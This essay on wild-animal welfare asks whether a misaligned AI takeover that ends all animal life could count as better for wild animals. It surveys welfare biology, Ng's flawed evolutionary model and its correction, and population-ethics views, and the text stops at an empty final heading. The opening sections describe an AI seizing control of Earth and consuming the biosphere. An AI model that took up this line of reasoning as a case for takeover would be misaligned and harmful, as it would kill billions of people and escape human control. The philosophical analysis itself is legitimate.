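# Whether wild animals' lives are net negative, and what that implies for AI extinction scenarios

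## The argument and the ethics it assumes

Wild-animal suffering is the pain, fear and distress of animals that live outside human care. Hunger, disease, parasites, cold and predators cause much of it. Some philosophers and economists believe it outweighs all of these animals' enjoyment, a belief that complicates the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in that debate worry about misaligned AI, which is AI whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. They worry most about an AI takeover, in which such a system gains lasting control of Earth, with or without killing humans or other animals.

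Suppose an AI takes over and has a use for everything on the planet. It covers the land with computing hardware and solar panels, takes energy and minerals from the sea, and breaks down forests and soil for their matter. Humans, elephants, herring and ants all die out. Nearly everyone would call this a catastrophe. But if wild animals' suffering outweighs their enjoyment, the AI has also prevented an enormous amount of suffering that would have continued for as long as animals existed. Someone might conclude that the takeover was an improvement, at least for wild animals.

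That question is partly about biology, partly about forecasting and partly about ethics. A reader could accept every empirical claim and still reject the conclusion on ethical grounds.

### Welfare and net-negative lives

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a new science called welfare biology, which would study living things and their environment with respect to their welfare. He defined an individual's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering, and illustrated this with a graph of how the individual feels over time. The curve is above a neutral line when the individual feels good and below it when the individual feels bad. Welfare is the total area above the line minus the total area below it. If f(t) is the strength of feeling at time t, positive or negative, then welfare over a life is W = ∫ f(t) dt, taken from the life's beginning to its end.

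Only sentient beings, those able to have experiences that feel good or bad, have welfare in this sense. Ng allowed that a creature might see colours or sense pressure without liking or disliking any of it, and such a creature's welfare would be zero. A life is net negative if the area below the line is larger than the area above it. Such a life may still contain plenty of pleasure, and a life with a dreadful last hour may be net positive.

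The graph puts every feeling on one scale. Ng thought this was harmless because he believed that any differences in quality that matter are really differences in intensity, duration or side effects. People who doubt that weeks of basking in the sun could ever make up for being eaten alive will find the single scale harder to accept.

Writers on wild animals often conflate three claims: that most individual lives are net negative, that the total welfare of all wild animals is negative, and that wild animals suffer on a vast scale. The second is the predominance claim, and it does not follow from either of the others. Suppose two fish produce 1,000 young. If 998 die within days at a welfare of −1 each and two grow up and reach +600 each, almost all of these lives are net negative, yet their total welfare is +202. If the two survivors reach only +400 each, the total is −198, although the same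 number of lives are net negative and the 998 suffer just as much. Total welfare can also be negative when most lives are good, as with nine animals at +1 and one at −20.

### The argument in steps

With these terms, the argument about AI runs as follows.

1. Wild animals' total welfare is negative.
2. An outcome without that welfare is better in that respect.
3. An AI takeover would end wild-animal life.
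4. The alternative, continued human control, would leave wild animals' total welfare negative.

Therefore an AI takeover would be better for wild animals.

Here, "better for wild animals" means that an outcome is better when we consider only wild-animal welfare. It does not mean that a herring that never hatches is better off than one that does, because the first herring never exists.

Ng's case for premise 1 is evolutionary and rests on how many animals die before they breed. But even a proof of premise 1 would support the conclusion less than it seems to, because an AI can only prevent future suffering. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen frames the general question about human extinction as a comparison between possible histories that share the actual past and differ from some date onwards. Today's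 balance of suffering and enjoyment then matters mainly as evidence about the future balance. If humans would one day learn to make wild lives good, premise 1 could be true now and the conclusion false.

Mogensen also discusses what to compare extinction with. When a bus kills a young woman, we measure her loss against the life she would have had if there had been no bus, and we ignore the possibility that it might only have crippled her. By the same reasoning, we should compare an AI takeover with a future in which the threat never arises, not one in which the AI arrives ten years later.

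Premise 3 concerns biosphere destruction, the end of all or nearly all animal life on Earth, which is a much bigger event than human extinction. Mogensen points out that an engineered pandemic could kill every human but would be unlikely to threaten distantly related animals. Those animals would continue to suffer, perhaps in greater numbers once farmland ran wild. An AI might destroy the biosphere because it would still be operating after humans died out and would seek resources, though it might not take all of them.

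Philosophers who study extinction distinguish the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and the four premises concern only the condition. Starving, burning or poisoning every animal on Earth would cause suffering that counts against extinction. That suffering might be small compared with the suffering that would occur if animals survived. Most of those animals would have died soon anyway, often badly, and animal life could otherwise continue for something like a billion years, until the brightening Sun destroys it.

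### What ethical views imply about an empty Earth

Premise 2, that an outcome without negative welfare is better in that respect, sounds close to a truism. It is one on the total view, according to which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. An Earth without sentient life contains zero welfare, which is more than any negative amount. But if wild animals' total welfare is even slightly positive, an empty Earth is worse on this view. For someone who holds the total view, the conclusion therefore depends on whether wild animals' total welfare is positive or negative, which nobody has measured.

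Critical-level utilitarianism, a close relative of the total view, subtracts a fixed amount c from each individual's welfare before adding up, so a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds c. If c is 5, an animal with a welfare of +1 makes the world worse by 4. Philosophers adopt this view partly to avoid the total view's implication that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent ones, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen finds it disturbingly plausible that the great majority of wild animals fall below any level high enough to avoid that conclusion, even if their lives are good for them. An empty Earth could then be better even if premise 1 is false. Some defenders of the view would set a lower level for animals whose lives are less unified over time. Mogensen replies that the repugnant conclusion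 then returns, because a large enough population of ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of people with excellent lives.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering more weight than creating enjoyment. The most extreme of them, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering and aims to minimize it. On that view, an Earth without sentient life is as good as Earth can get. The argument then no longer needs Premise 1, because a vast amount of suffering is enough, however much enjoyment accompanies it. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian would apparently have to approve of using a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that killing only humans would leave the other animals suffering, so the objection should concern the end of all sentient life. The philosopher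 Matti Häyry revises negative utilitarianism in *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) to avoid a duty of this kind.

A milder version holds that some suffering is so terrible that no number of happy lives could make up for it. On this view, it would be bad for animal life to continue if even a few animals will ever suffer that badly. Its supporters can avoid this conclusion by setting the threshold so high that no life will ever cross it, but then the principle seems to me to have no practical use.

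Other philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, according to which adding a net-negative life makes an outcome worse, but adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen shows that this does not immediately imply that an empty Earth would be better, even though good lives add nothing in the future's favour. His argument represents populations as lists of welfare scores, starting with one person, (5). Adding two people with good lives gives (5, 1, 1), and by the asymmetry (5) is not better than that. Changing the newcomers' scores gives (5, −1, 5), which is better than (5, 1, 1) because the same people exist and one gains 4 while the other loses 2. It follows that (5) is not better than (5, −1, 5), although the longer list contains a net-negative life. Good lives can therefore partly offset bad ones, even if adding good lives alone does not make an outcome better.

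That reply helps less with wild animals than with people, because it works only if the good lives are good enough to absorb the bad ones. If the longer list is instead (5, −5, 1), which is plainly worse than (5, 1, 1), the reasoning doesn't rule out that (5) is better. So if wild animals' total welfare is heavily negative, the asymmetry may well support premise 2 after all.

The stricter position, on which only harm to individuals who already exist counts, does not support the argument. Most wild animals live short lives, so nearly all the suffering at stake belongs to animals not yet born, and on this position preventing their births is no gain. Only the animals alive when the AI arrives count, and killing them harms them unless the rest of their lives would have been bad.

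Finally, some people value species, ecosystems or living things whether or not anything in them can feel. For them, almost nothing would offset the loss if Earth were empty, and premise 2 matters little even if it is true. Some of them do think human extinction would be good. Paul Taylor, who held that all living things have moral status, wrote in 1981 that from the standpoint of the rest of life our disappearance would probably deserve a "Good riddance!" The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, partly for the sake of the biosphere.

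The environmental case for human extinction assumes that nature survives us. *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?* describes a picture many people find comforting, in which plants and animals reclaim the cities after a nuclear war or runaway warming. But an AI that outlived humanity would use the same resources that nature needs, and use them more capably. If this destroyed the biosphere, the environmental case would fail. That case also can't be combined with the argument from wild-animal suffering to make a stronger one, because it requires nature to outlast humanity, while the argument from suffering requires nature to end.

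### From better for wild animals to better overall

If all four premises hold, the outcome is better in one respect, but other respects also matter, starting with the deaths of more than eight billion people.

Philosophers disagree about what matters in human extinction besides how it happens. On equivalence views, nothing else does, so mass killing would be terrible but there would be nothing bad about everyone freely choosing to have no more children. On further-loss views, something more is lost once nobody is left, such as the welfare of future people, art, science or unfinished projects. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady population. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, because human life is so bad or because humans do so much damage, but nearly all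 of them condemn killing people to bring extinction about. The killing in a violent AI takeover is therefore very bad on all three positions, and the disagreement is about humanity's absence afterwards.

On the total view, resolving that disagreement means adding wild animals' negative welfare to the welfare of future humans, farmed animals and any sentient machines that humans or the AI would create. A good human future could outweigh the suffering in the wild, but expanding factory farms could add to the total suffering.

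Mogensen discussed the animal-welfare argument for human extinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The interview was recorded on 3 December 2025, according to Qureshi and Wiblin. Part of this argument makes the opposite assumption about wild animals from the argument about AI. People who favour human extinction for the sake of wild animals usually complain that we destroy their habitats and reduce their numbers, but on a utilitarian view this is a harm only if those animals have lives worth living. Mogensen thinks the idyllic picture of life in the wild is mistaken, though he sees no especially strong reason to believe that suffering predominates there. If it did, the complaint about shrinking wildlife would fail, and the case against humanity would have to rest on farmed animals.

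In discussing farmed animals, Mogensen questions the assumption that enough bad lives can always outweigh any number of good ones. His argument has two main premises. The first is that enough lives barely worth living could make up for any number of lives barely not worth living. The second, which rejects the repugnant conclusion, is that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of barely good ones. With a few technical assumptions, it follows that some number of excellent lives is worth adding however many mildly net-negative lives come with them. Mogensen warns that humans should distrust a result so convenient for them. Applied to wild animals, the result would mean that a splendid human future could outweigh any number of slightly bad insect lives. It doesn't cover very bad lives, and it is far from clear that a life that ends in starving or being eaten soon after birth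 is only slightly bad.

Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he suspects extinction would still be a very bad thing, though the arguments should make people somewhat less certain of it. He said humanity might end or limit its worst treatment of animals, as it came to reject slavery almost everywhere. He also argued that the arguments would at most justify voluntary extinction, which is not the kind people fear, and that an asteroid or a hostile AI would kill wild animals too. If a superintelligent system turned everything within reach into paperclip factories, he said, that was "probably not going to be good news for the biosphere as a whole".

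The last reason matters only to people who think wild animals' lives are worth living, or that killing the animals is wrong in itself. Someone who accepts premise 1 will see the AI's destruction of the biosphere as the point in the AI's favour. Mogensen's other reasons do not depend on who is right about this.

### From better overall to permissible

It may be wrong to bring about an outcome even if it is better overall. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses her organs to save five others leaves more people alive, but most people think she commits murder. If humans have a right not to be killed, the same objection applies to anyone who kills eight billion people by releasing a dangerous AI for the animals' sake. More generally, Ng wrote that welfare biology might establish that some action would raise animals' welfare, but that whether we ought to take it depends on a moral premise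 that the science cannot supply.

Strict utilitarians recognise no such rights, so they need other reasons not to kill everyone. Simon Knutsson (2019), a philosopher sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, argues that ordinary utilitarianism, like the negative kind, would make it right to kill everyone painlessly if the future sum of welfare were negative or if happier beings could replace us. He describes practical replies open to both kinds of utilitarian. For example, people with unusual values have strong tactical reasons to compromise with everyone else, because they are then more likely to get at least what matters most to them. A group known to favour killing everybody would be unlikely to get help with reducing suffering.

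Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, because destroying the biosphere would be irreversible. People who survive can go on studying how animals fare and may learn to help them, but nobody could restore a biosphere after finding that its animals had been happy. Uncertainty can also favour an empty Earth, however, under the common proposal to weigh each ethical theory's verdict by one's confidence in it. Mogensen notes that a person who is 80 per cent confident in the total view and 20 per cent confident in a critical level of 5 should then behave roughly as if the critical level were 1, which lowers the value assigned to animal lives that are barely worth living.

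For suffering-focused people in particular, a misaligned AI would also be a poor way to reduce suffering. Knutsson points out that such a system might spread beyond Earth in search of resources and create far more sentient beings than it destroyed. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Mogensen for 80,000 Hours, gave a different reason why negative utilitarians do not favour working towards human extinction. They care far more about preventing futures in which some group deliberately tries to cause as much suffering as is physically possible. Compared with those futures, one in which suffering arises only by accident or neglect already has a value close to zero, so ending all sentient life would achieve little.

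## Why high infant mortality suggests more suffering than enjoyment

### Nearly all the young die

A female bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood, and a common scallop releases about 2,000,000 in a single spawning. Ng included both figures in his 1995 paper to show how few young animals can survive. In a population of roughly constant size, each parent leaves on average one offspring that lives long enough to breed. A pair of bullfrogs that spawns once therefore leaves an average of two survivors from a brood of 6,000, and the other 5,998 die before breeding. If the pair spawns five times, it still leaves an average of two survivors, from 30,000 eggs.

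Better conditions would not change this for long. If food became more plentiful, more tadpoles would survive, and the population would grow until hunger, disease or predators stopped it. The nonprofit Animal Ethics also argues in *Evolutionary reasons why suffering prevails in nature* that exponential growth would soon outpace any increase in resources.

Oscar Horta, a philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela, used these facts in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010) to argue against the common belief that wild animals mostly live happily. He starts from a standard equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of animals, r is how fast they multiply when there is plenty of room, and K is the largest number their environment can support. Once N reaches K, growth stops, and every further birth requires a death. Biologists named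 two ways of reproducing after r and K. K-selected animals, such as elephants, have few young and look after them, while r-selected animals have a great many and give them little or no care.

According to Horta, r-selection is the rule among invertebrates, by far the most numerous animals, and is widespread among fishes, amphibians and reptiles. A sunfish can lay 300 million eggs at a time. Biologists have criticised the theory of r- and K-selection, but Horta (2015) replies in *The Problem of Evil in Nature* that his argument requires only that some species produce many young and others protect a few.

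Most animals that are born or hatch are small, and most of them die young. People easily overlook this because they picture very unusual animals, such as adult gazelles. A gazelle killed by a lion may have had years of grazing and mating, and someone could reasonably think its life was worth living.

Ng thought that a life of this kind almost certainly contains more suffering than enjoyment. Most of these animals starve or are eaten before they can mate, and he considered mating a major source of enjoyment in most species. Even males that reach adulthood may never mate, because in many species a small fraction of the strongest males do all the mating. He admitted that his conclusion couldn't be proved mathematically, but found it hard to imagine that such a life could be good.

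If he is right, most wild lives are net negative, though that alone does not establish the predominance claim.

### How bad is an early death?

Ng illustrated the balance with an imaginary asexual species in which each adult has ten offspring and three of them survive to breed. A survivor's life has a welfare of +2 and a life that ends early has a welfare of −1, so the ten offspring have a total welfare of 3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1. The species is successful by biological standards, since its population triples every generation, but its net suffering triples as well. If the population starts with ten adults, their offspring have a total welfare of −10, and the generation twenty generations later has a total of about −35 billion.

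If each adult instead had five offspring and two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1. The population would grow more slowly, but its growth would add welfare instead of misery. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard description of competing species, the numbers at which populations settle do not depend on how fast each species can breed. Ng therefore hoped that lower birth rates could one day make wild animals much better off without reducing their numbers, though he thought humans would need far more science before trying this.

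The negative result for ten offspring depends on weights that Ng made up. If an early death counts as −0.5 instead of −1, the total becomes 3 × 2 − 7 × 0.5 = +2.5, with the same number of deaths. But a species that triples every generation has an unusually high survival rate. In a stable population, only one of the ten would survive, and the total would be 2 − 9 = −7 with the original weights and 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 if an early death counts as −0.5.

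In general, if n young die for each one that survives, total welfare is positive only if the survivor's life is more than n times as good as an early death is bad. For the bullfrogs with 6,000 eggs, n is about 3,000 if every egg hatches. That ratio is demanding, but a frog that lives for several years could in principle make up for 3,000 deaths that take a minute each, since a year contains more than 500,000 minutes.

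Horta tried to put a figure on the suffering of young Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. The stock weighed about 33,700 tons in 2007, which he treats as a million adults of 33.7 kilograms each. He supposes that each lays 2 million eggs, or 2 trillion in all. He gives an egg a 10 per cent chance of becoming a young fish and gives young fish a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and he assumes that they suffer for only ten seconds before they die. The expected suffering is 2 trillion × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 200 billion seconds, or about 6,338 years, each time the cod spawn. Sixty years of annual spawning bring it to some 380,000 years. (He counts every cod as an egg-layer, but halving the result would hardly make it less striking.)

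This calculation leaves out whatever the adults feel. Nobody knows how intense a young cod's suffering in its last ten seconds is compared with an adult's enjoyment. If they are equally intense, a million adults would each need about 56 hours of net enjoyment a year to balance the 200 billion seconds of suffering. If the suffering is a hundred times as intense, each adult would need more than 5,500 of the year's 8,760 hours.

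Horta concedes that the shortness of these lives and doubts about sentience reduce the expected suffering, but he thinks the young outnumber the survivors by so much that suffering still outweighs enjoyment. In 2015 he added that even mild suffering is enormous in total when a huge number of animals undergo it. That is true, but it doesn't show whether total suffering exceeds total enjoyment. According to Animal Ethics, there are no data yet on how welfare varies with age in any wild population, so any weights given to different ages are still guesses.

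### Ng's evolutionary model

Ng also tried to work out from theory how much suffering and enjoyment natural selection would produce. He assumed that feelings exist to motivate animals. Eating and mating feel good, hunger and injury feel bad, and animals that respond to the difference leave more descendants. This explains why eating feels better than starving, but not why any animal suffers. An animal that felt ecstatic when it ate and merely content when it starved would have just as much reason to look for food.

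Ng answers that feelings use energy and tissue, and that each further unit of feeling uses more than the last. Suppose the strength of a feeling is the square root of the resources it uses. If an animal feels +10 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, the gap between success and failure is 10 and the animal uses 100 units of resources. If it feels +5 and −5, the gap is the same but it uses only 25 + 25 = 50 units. As long as suffering uses about as many resources as enjoyment, selection will favour animals that feel both.

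That example has one failure for each success. In a prolific species, n animals fail for each one that succeeds, and all n of them bear the cost of suffering. Let C_E be the resources that go into a successful animal's enjoyment and E(C_E) the enjoyment they produce. C_S and S(C_S) are the same quantities for a failing animal's suffering. Ng assumed that selection maximises the gap E(C_E) + S(C_S) for a given total cost, C_E + nC_S. At the maximum,

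nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S),

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. The last unit that goes into suffering must yield n times as much feeling as the last unit that goes into enjoyment, because n animals have to pay for it. Since returns diminish, suffering yields that much only while there is little of it. Each failing animal therefore suffers less than a successful animal enjoys itself.

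Ng called this a kind of "God-made" fairness between species, because the more likely failure is, the less it hurts relative to the joy of success. He found, contrary to what he had suspected, that the condition stays the same for clever animals that weigh their chances before deciding how hard to try, because they also try harder when the gap is bigger.

Ng drew the curves for two failures per success and concluded from the diagram that two small amounts of suffering add up to more than one large enjoyment (nS > E, with n = 2). His general result, which he called the Buddhist Premise, is that if enjoyment and suffering have the same costs and both have diminishing returns, evolution produces more total suffering than total enjoyment.

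### The error in the proof

The Buddhist Premise went uncorrected for 24 years, until Zach Groff (now Zach Freitas-Groff), a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, noticed a mistake and worked with Ng to correct it (Wild Animal Initiative, *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature*, 2019). *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) keeps the condition nE′ = S′ but shows that nS > E does not follow from it.

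The counterexample sets the strength of a feeling equal to the resources it uses, raised to the power 3/4. Returns diminish, as Ng required, since sixteen times the resources produce only eight times the feeling. The condition then gives C_E = n⁴C_S, so E = n³S. With ten failures per success, the successful animal enjoys 1,000 times as much as one failing animal suffers. The ten failing animals together suffer 10 times as much as one, so total enjoyment is 100 times total suffering.

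If returns diminish faster, the result reverses. If feeling is proportional to the cube root of the resources used, eight times the resources only double the feeling, and E equals S times the square root of n. When n is 10, the successful animal's enjoyment is about 3.2 times one failing animal's suffering, so the ten failing animals together suffer about three times as much as it enjoys. If feeling is proportional to the square root of the resources, E = nS, and total enjoyment equals total suffering.

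Groff and Ng found a general condition behind these cases. Since n = S′/E′, the inequality nS > E is equivalent to SS′ > EE′, and SS′ is half the slope of S². Failing animals get fewer resources than successful ones, so suffering predominates if the square of the function is concave, meaning that its slope falls as resource costs rise. Squaring cost to the power 1/3 gives cost to the power 2/3, which flattens out as costs rise, while squaring cost to the power 3/4 gives cost to the power 3/2, which gets steeper.

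Diminishing returns are a natural assumption, because people and animals get used to repeated stimuli. But there is no obvious evidence about the square of the function, and hardly anyone has an intuition about it. Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate.

They also worked through a logarithmic curve, which they chose based on findings from perception and economics. People can tell a 100-centimetre line from a 110-centimetre one about as easily as a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one, and life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Neither finding concerns the resources an animal uses to produce feelings, and in a talk of the same title Groff called the reasoning very speculative.

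In this version the strength of a feeling is ln(αC + 1), where C is its cost. The parameter α measures how readily an animal turns resources into feeling, and M is the average budget for feelings per animal. Multiplied together, they indicate how much feeling the animals can afford. The average excess of suffering over enjoyment per animal is

(1/(n + 1)) × ln[(αM + 1)ⁿ⁻¹(n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ / (2ⁿ⁻¹nⁿ)].

Suppose again that ten animals fail for each that succeeds. If αM = 1, each failing animal suffers about 0.095, for a total of 0.95, and the successful one enjoys about 2.40. The average excess of suffering is −0.13, so enjoyment predominates. If αM = 10, each failing animal suffers about 1.80, for a total of 18, and the successful one enjoys about 4.10. The average excess is then +1.26, so suffering predominates by a wide margin. Other values of n give the following results, where a positive number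 means that suffering predominates.

| Failures per success (n) | αM = 1 | αM = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.47 |
| 10 | −0.13 | +1.26 |
| 100 | −0.04 | +1.64 |

A larger budget always shifts the balance towards suffering, but a higher death rate can shift it either way. When αM is 10, more failures make the average worse, but when αM is 1, going from two failures to ten makes it slightly better.

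M has no clear counterpart in real animals. Groff and Ng suggest that it might reflect how intense an animal's experiences are, in which case animals that feel more strongly would tend to have a worse balance of enjoyment and suffering. It might also reflect body size, but larger animals may need more resources to produce the same feeling, which would make α smaller and could cancel the effect.

### What the correction leaves standing

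The correction removes the model's support for the claim that suffering predominates, but it does not show that enjoyment predominates. Groff and Ng urged other writers to become more agnostic, since many had cited the 1995 paper. The population argument does not depend on the model, so the correction does not refute it. *Most animals have bad lives*, a 2025 blog post, restates that argument in its simplest form: an animal that lives for a week and then starves or is eaten alive has probably not enjoyed enough to outweigh so bad a death.

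However, the model suggests a reply to the population argument. Groff compared a species in which 50 of every 100 young die shortly after birth with one in which 99 do. According to the model, each of the 99 should suffer less than each of the 50. In Ng's example with ten offspring, the −1 for an early death would then move towards zero as early deaths became more common. The high death toll that makes the population argument persuasive would therefore also make each death less bad.

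This reply works only if feelings reward reproductive success and punish failure. Groff and Ng acknowledge that feelings may instead regulate mood or help an animal concentrate on threats and opportunities. The balance of suffering and enjoyment would then depend on how often such situations arise, and we could infer much less from the proportion of young that die. Mal Graham of Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that studies how wild animals fare, gave the example of ants when discussing Groff's talk. The vast majority of ants never reproduce, but it would be rash to infer from this that they are miserable.

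Lukas Gloor attacks the reply in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He calls it the Evening Out Argument and compares suffering to an alarm that can be loud only if it seldom goes off. Gloor finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and gain little from learning to protect their legs. But baby sea turtles that survive may need their limbs for another 50 to 80 years, so learning from pain is very useful to them, even though most die very young. Only survivors breed, and selection can't delay the onset of pain until the dangerous period has passed, so the turtles that die young feel it too.

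That objection seems right but limited, and Gloor has others that do not depend on infant mortality. However common hunger is, it has to persist for as long as an animal needs food, because an animal that got used to it would stop foraging. Internal parasites and arthritis can cause years of pain that serves no purpose, and natural selection does little to prevent it if the animal can still breed or has already done so. Pointless bliss is not equally common, because a permanently blissful animal would probably fail to feed itself. Evolution also works by small changes to inherited designs, so an animal may suffer in ways that an efficient design would avoid.

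These points also count against Ng's original proof, which assumes that selection distributes feelings efficiently. Gloor thinks people should either stay uncertain about whether suffering predominates or study the lives of representative animals. When the correction came out in 2019, the essayist Brian Tomasik had similarly recommended watching videos of wild animals and reading about their lives, and Groff agreed that arguments like the one in his paper deserve relatively little weight. In a comment on Gloor's post, Jim Buhler doubted that watching animals would lead to better judgements than evolutionary theory does. If neither method is any good, he wrote, there may be no evidence that should change anyone's mind very much.

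## Reasons for doubt, and who holds which view

Death rates and evolutionary theory don't settle whether wild animals' total welfare is negative, so any verdict also depends on judgements about when animals begin to feel, how badly they die, how pleasant their ordinary days are, how much comfort makes up for a minute of agony, and which animals to count. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit dispute the pessimists' judgements on most of these points. They claim only that the view that most wild lives are good is at least as plausible as the opposite.

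### When animals begin to feel

Most of the deaths counted in the population argument are those of eggs and very young animals. An egg eaten before it can feel anything has a welfare of zero, so if sentience begins late in development, most of the deaths counted involve no suffering.

According to research that Browning and Veit cite, sentience may begin anywhere from before hatching to several months after birth, depending on the species. Larvae with undeveloped brains and sense organs may feel very little. Brains also use a lot of energy, and if larvae survive mostly by luck, being able to suffer does little to help them. In *Optimism about Wild Fish Welfare* (2024), the philosopher Kyle York argues that the youngest fish larvae are probably not sentient and that most larval deaths happen at that stage. He concludes that a neutral or positive balance of welfare among wild fish is just as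 plausible as a negative one.

How developed animals are at birth or hatching is a rough clue to when they become sentient. Precocial animals, such as brush turkeys that can fly within a day, tend to show signs of sentience earlier than altricial animals, which are born helpless. But Animal Ethics' *The development of sentience in juvenile animals* adds that small animals, which also tend to breed faster, are usually more precocial than large ones. This is a problem for optimists, because the young of these small animals die in the greatest numbers.

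A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog offers an opposing calculation in *Most animals have bad lives*. For each adult fish that breeds, the blogger assumes 10,000 early larvae that each take ten minutes to die and have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and 1,000 older larvae that each take a day to die and have a 50 per cent chance. The adult lives for a year and has a 75 per cent chance. Weighted by the chance of sentience, this would give about 507 days of dying young and 274 days of adult life, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. However, the older larvae account for 500 of the 507 days, so if they aren't sentient, only a week of dying remains. When the blogger uses York's numbers instead, wild fish spend about 190 trillion years dying for every 540 trillion years of adult life.

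### How bad their deaths are

Browning and Veit think the way a wild animal dies usually has little effect on how good or bad its life was overall. Predators tend to kill quickly, often with a bite to the skull or neck, because a wounded animal might get away. Hyenas and African wild dogs do eat animals alive, but such deaths may not be typical. Shock may also dull the pain. The explorer David Livingstone felt dreamy while a lion held him and noticed his injuries only after he had escaped. Rats that meet a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids, the body's own painkillers, reverses the effect. Browning and Veit's explanation is that pain helps an animal learn to avoid danger and makes it rest an injury, but hinders it during an escape.

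The philosopher Jeff McMahan draws a gloomier conclusion from human reports, since some people remember extreme pain and terror. Natural selection also does not favor gentle deaths, so a dying animal gets relief only as a by-product of a reflex that helps other animals escape. Many animals die of hunger or disease, which can take days or weeks, though Browning and Veit expect a slow death to be less intense than a quick one.

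McMahan says the slower deaths by predation take 15 minutes or more. Fifteen minutes is about 1/350,000 of a ten-year life, but for a fish that starves at a week old, dying may take up much of its life. Browning and Veit reply that such a short life contains too few experiences to add much to the total, even if they are all bad. This is true of one fish, but the population argument is about thousands of such fish.

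### How good ordinary days are

Writers who think suffering predominates describe hunger, parasites, cold and fear at length. Browning and Veit complain that these writers seldom describe what animals enjoy. They also doubt that some of the suffering occurs. A chase usually lasts only a minute or two. Prey animals avoid good feeding grounds and breed less when predators are around, which some writers take as a sign of constant dread. But caution could produce the same behaviour without fear, and chronic stress weakens the immune system, so natural selection should keep it rare. Laboratory rats and mice do stay anxious after long exposure to predators, but they had little chance to escape.

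Browning and Veit also point out that bad feelings often come paired with good ones that at least partly offset them. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and eating feels good. Cold makes it look for shelter, and curling up in a den feels good. This argument works best for animals that find what they need, because a larva that never finds food feels hunger but never the pleasure of eating.

Other pleasures, such as play, courtship and company, don't depend on relieving any discomfort. Birds release opioids when they sing, which suggests that they enjoy it, and Franks and Sebo cite recent research indicating that fish can feel pleasure too, including in play. Browning and Veit expect exploration to feel good because animals benefit from knowing their surroundings. An animal that dies young may have explored, eaten well and rested comfortably, so an early death doesn't mean its life contained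 only suffering.

Their most ambitious suggestion is that being alive feels mildly good, since an animal that enjoys life will fight to keep it. If so, the effect could matter more than all the others, because it would apply to every waking minute. But an animal that dreaded danger without enjoying life would fight just as hard, so the evolutionary argument is weak. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that most animals' everyday lives aren't very pleasant, given the constant struggle, and offers no measurements either.

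A high birth rate is weak evidence about what an animal's daily life is like. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* reports that the juvenile stage of plant-eating insects is often their longest, sometimes lasting years, and that the young seldom seem to run short of food. Survival varies widely between places and years, even within one species. Many of these insects may therefore have plenty of time for enjoyment, if they are capable of it.

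### How to weigh agony against comfort

Browning and Veit rework Horta's cod example to show that long lives can outweigh many early deaths. A pair of cod produces 2 million eggs, and two of the young survive. On Horta's assumptions, the young suffer for an expected 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. The two survivors live for 16 years each, or 11,680 days between them. If agony scores −100 and ordinary life scores only +0.1, the young contribute about −230 and the survivors about +1,170. Enjoyment is then about five times suffering. (The paper says more than eight times, but its own figures give five.)

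This result assumes that the pair spawns only once. If it spawns every year, as Horta assumed, more young die but still only two survive. After five spawnings of 2 million eggs, the young contribute about −1,160 and the surplus is almost gone, and after a sixth, suffering predominates.

The scores of −100 and +0.1 also matter, because they imply that less than 17 hours of barely pleasant life would make up for a minute of the worst agony. Bentham's Bulldog says you would not accept ten minutes of torture for an extra week of life. A week is about 1,000 times as long as ten minutes, so anyone who refuses that trade rejects almost exactly the ratio that Browning and Veit use. Above a ratio of about 5,000, suffering predominates among the cod even if they spawn only once.

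Human intuitions about such trades may be a poor guide to fish. A commenter on *Most animals have bad lives* argues that losing a limb reduces a human's evolutionary fitness far more than a good meal increases it. For a young fish that will almost certainly die, a good meal might be worth a high risk of injury, so evolution may have given it strong pleasures and weaker pains. Bentham's Bulldog replies that simple brains might be worse at moderating pain, and that behaviour is better evidence than theory. Flies that eat food laced with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, thrash about and pull at their mouths, and some starve themselves to death. This suggests that flies find capsaicin very unpleasant, but it does not show how many hours of feeding would make up for it.

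Some philosophers deny that pleasure can compensate an animal for suffering. Christopher Belshaw argues that an animal's experiences are too loosely connected over time for later pleasures to make up for intense suffering. Tatjana Višak replies that pleasure is good for an animal when it occurs, whether or not its life forms a connected whole. Browning and Veit agree with Višak and want researchers to find out how animals weigh one experience against another.

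### Which animals dominate the count

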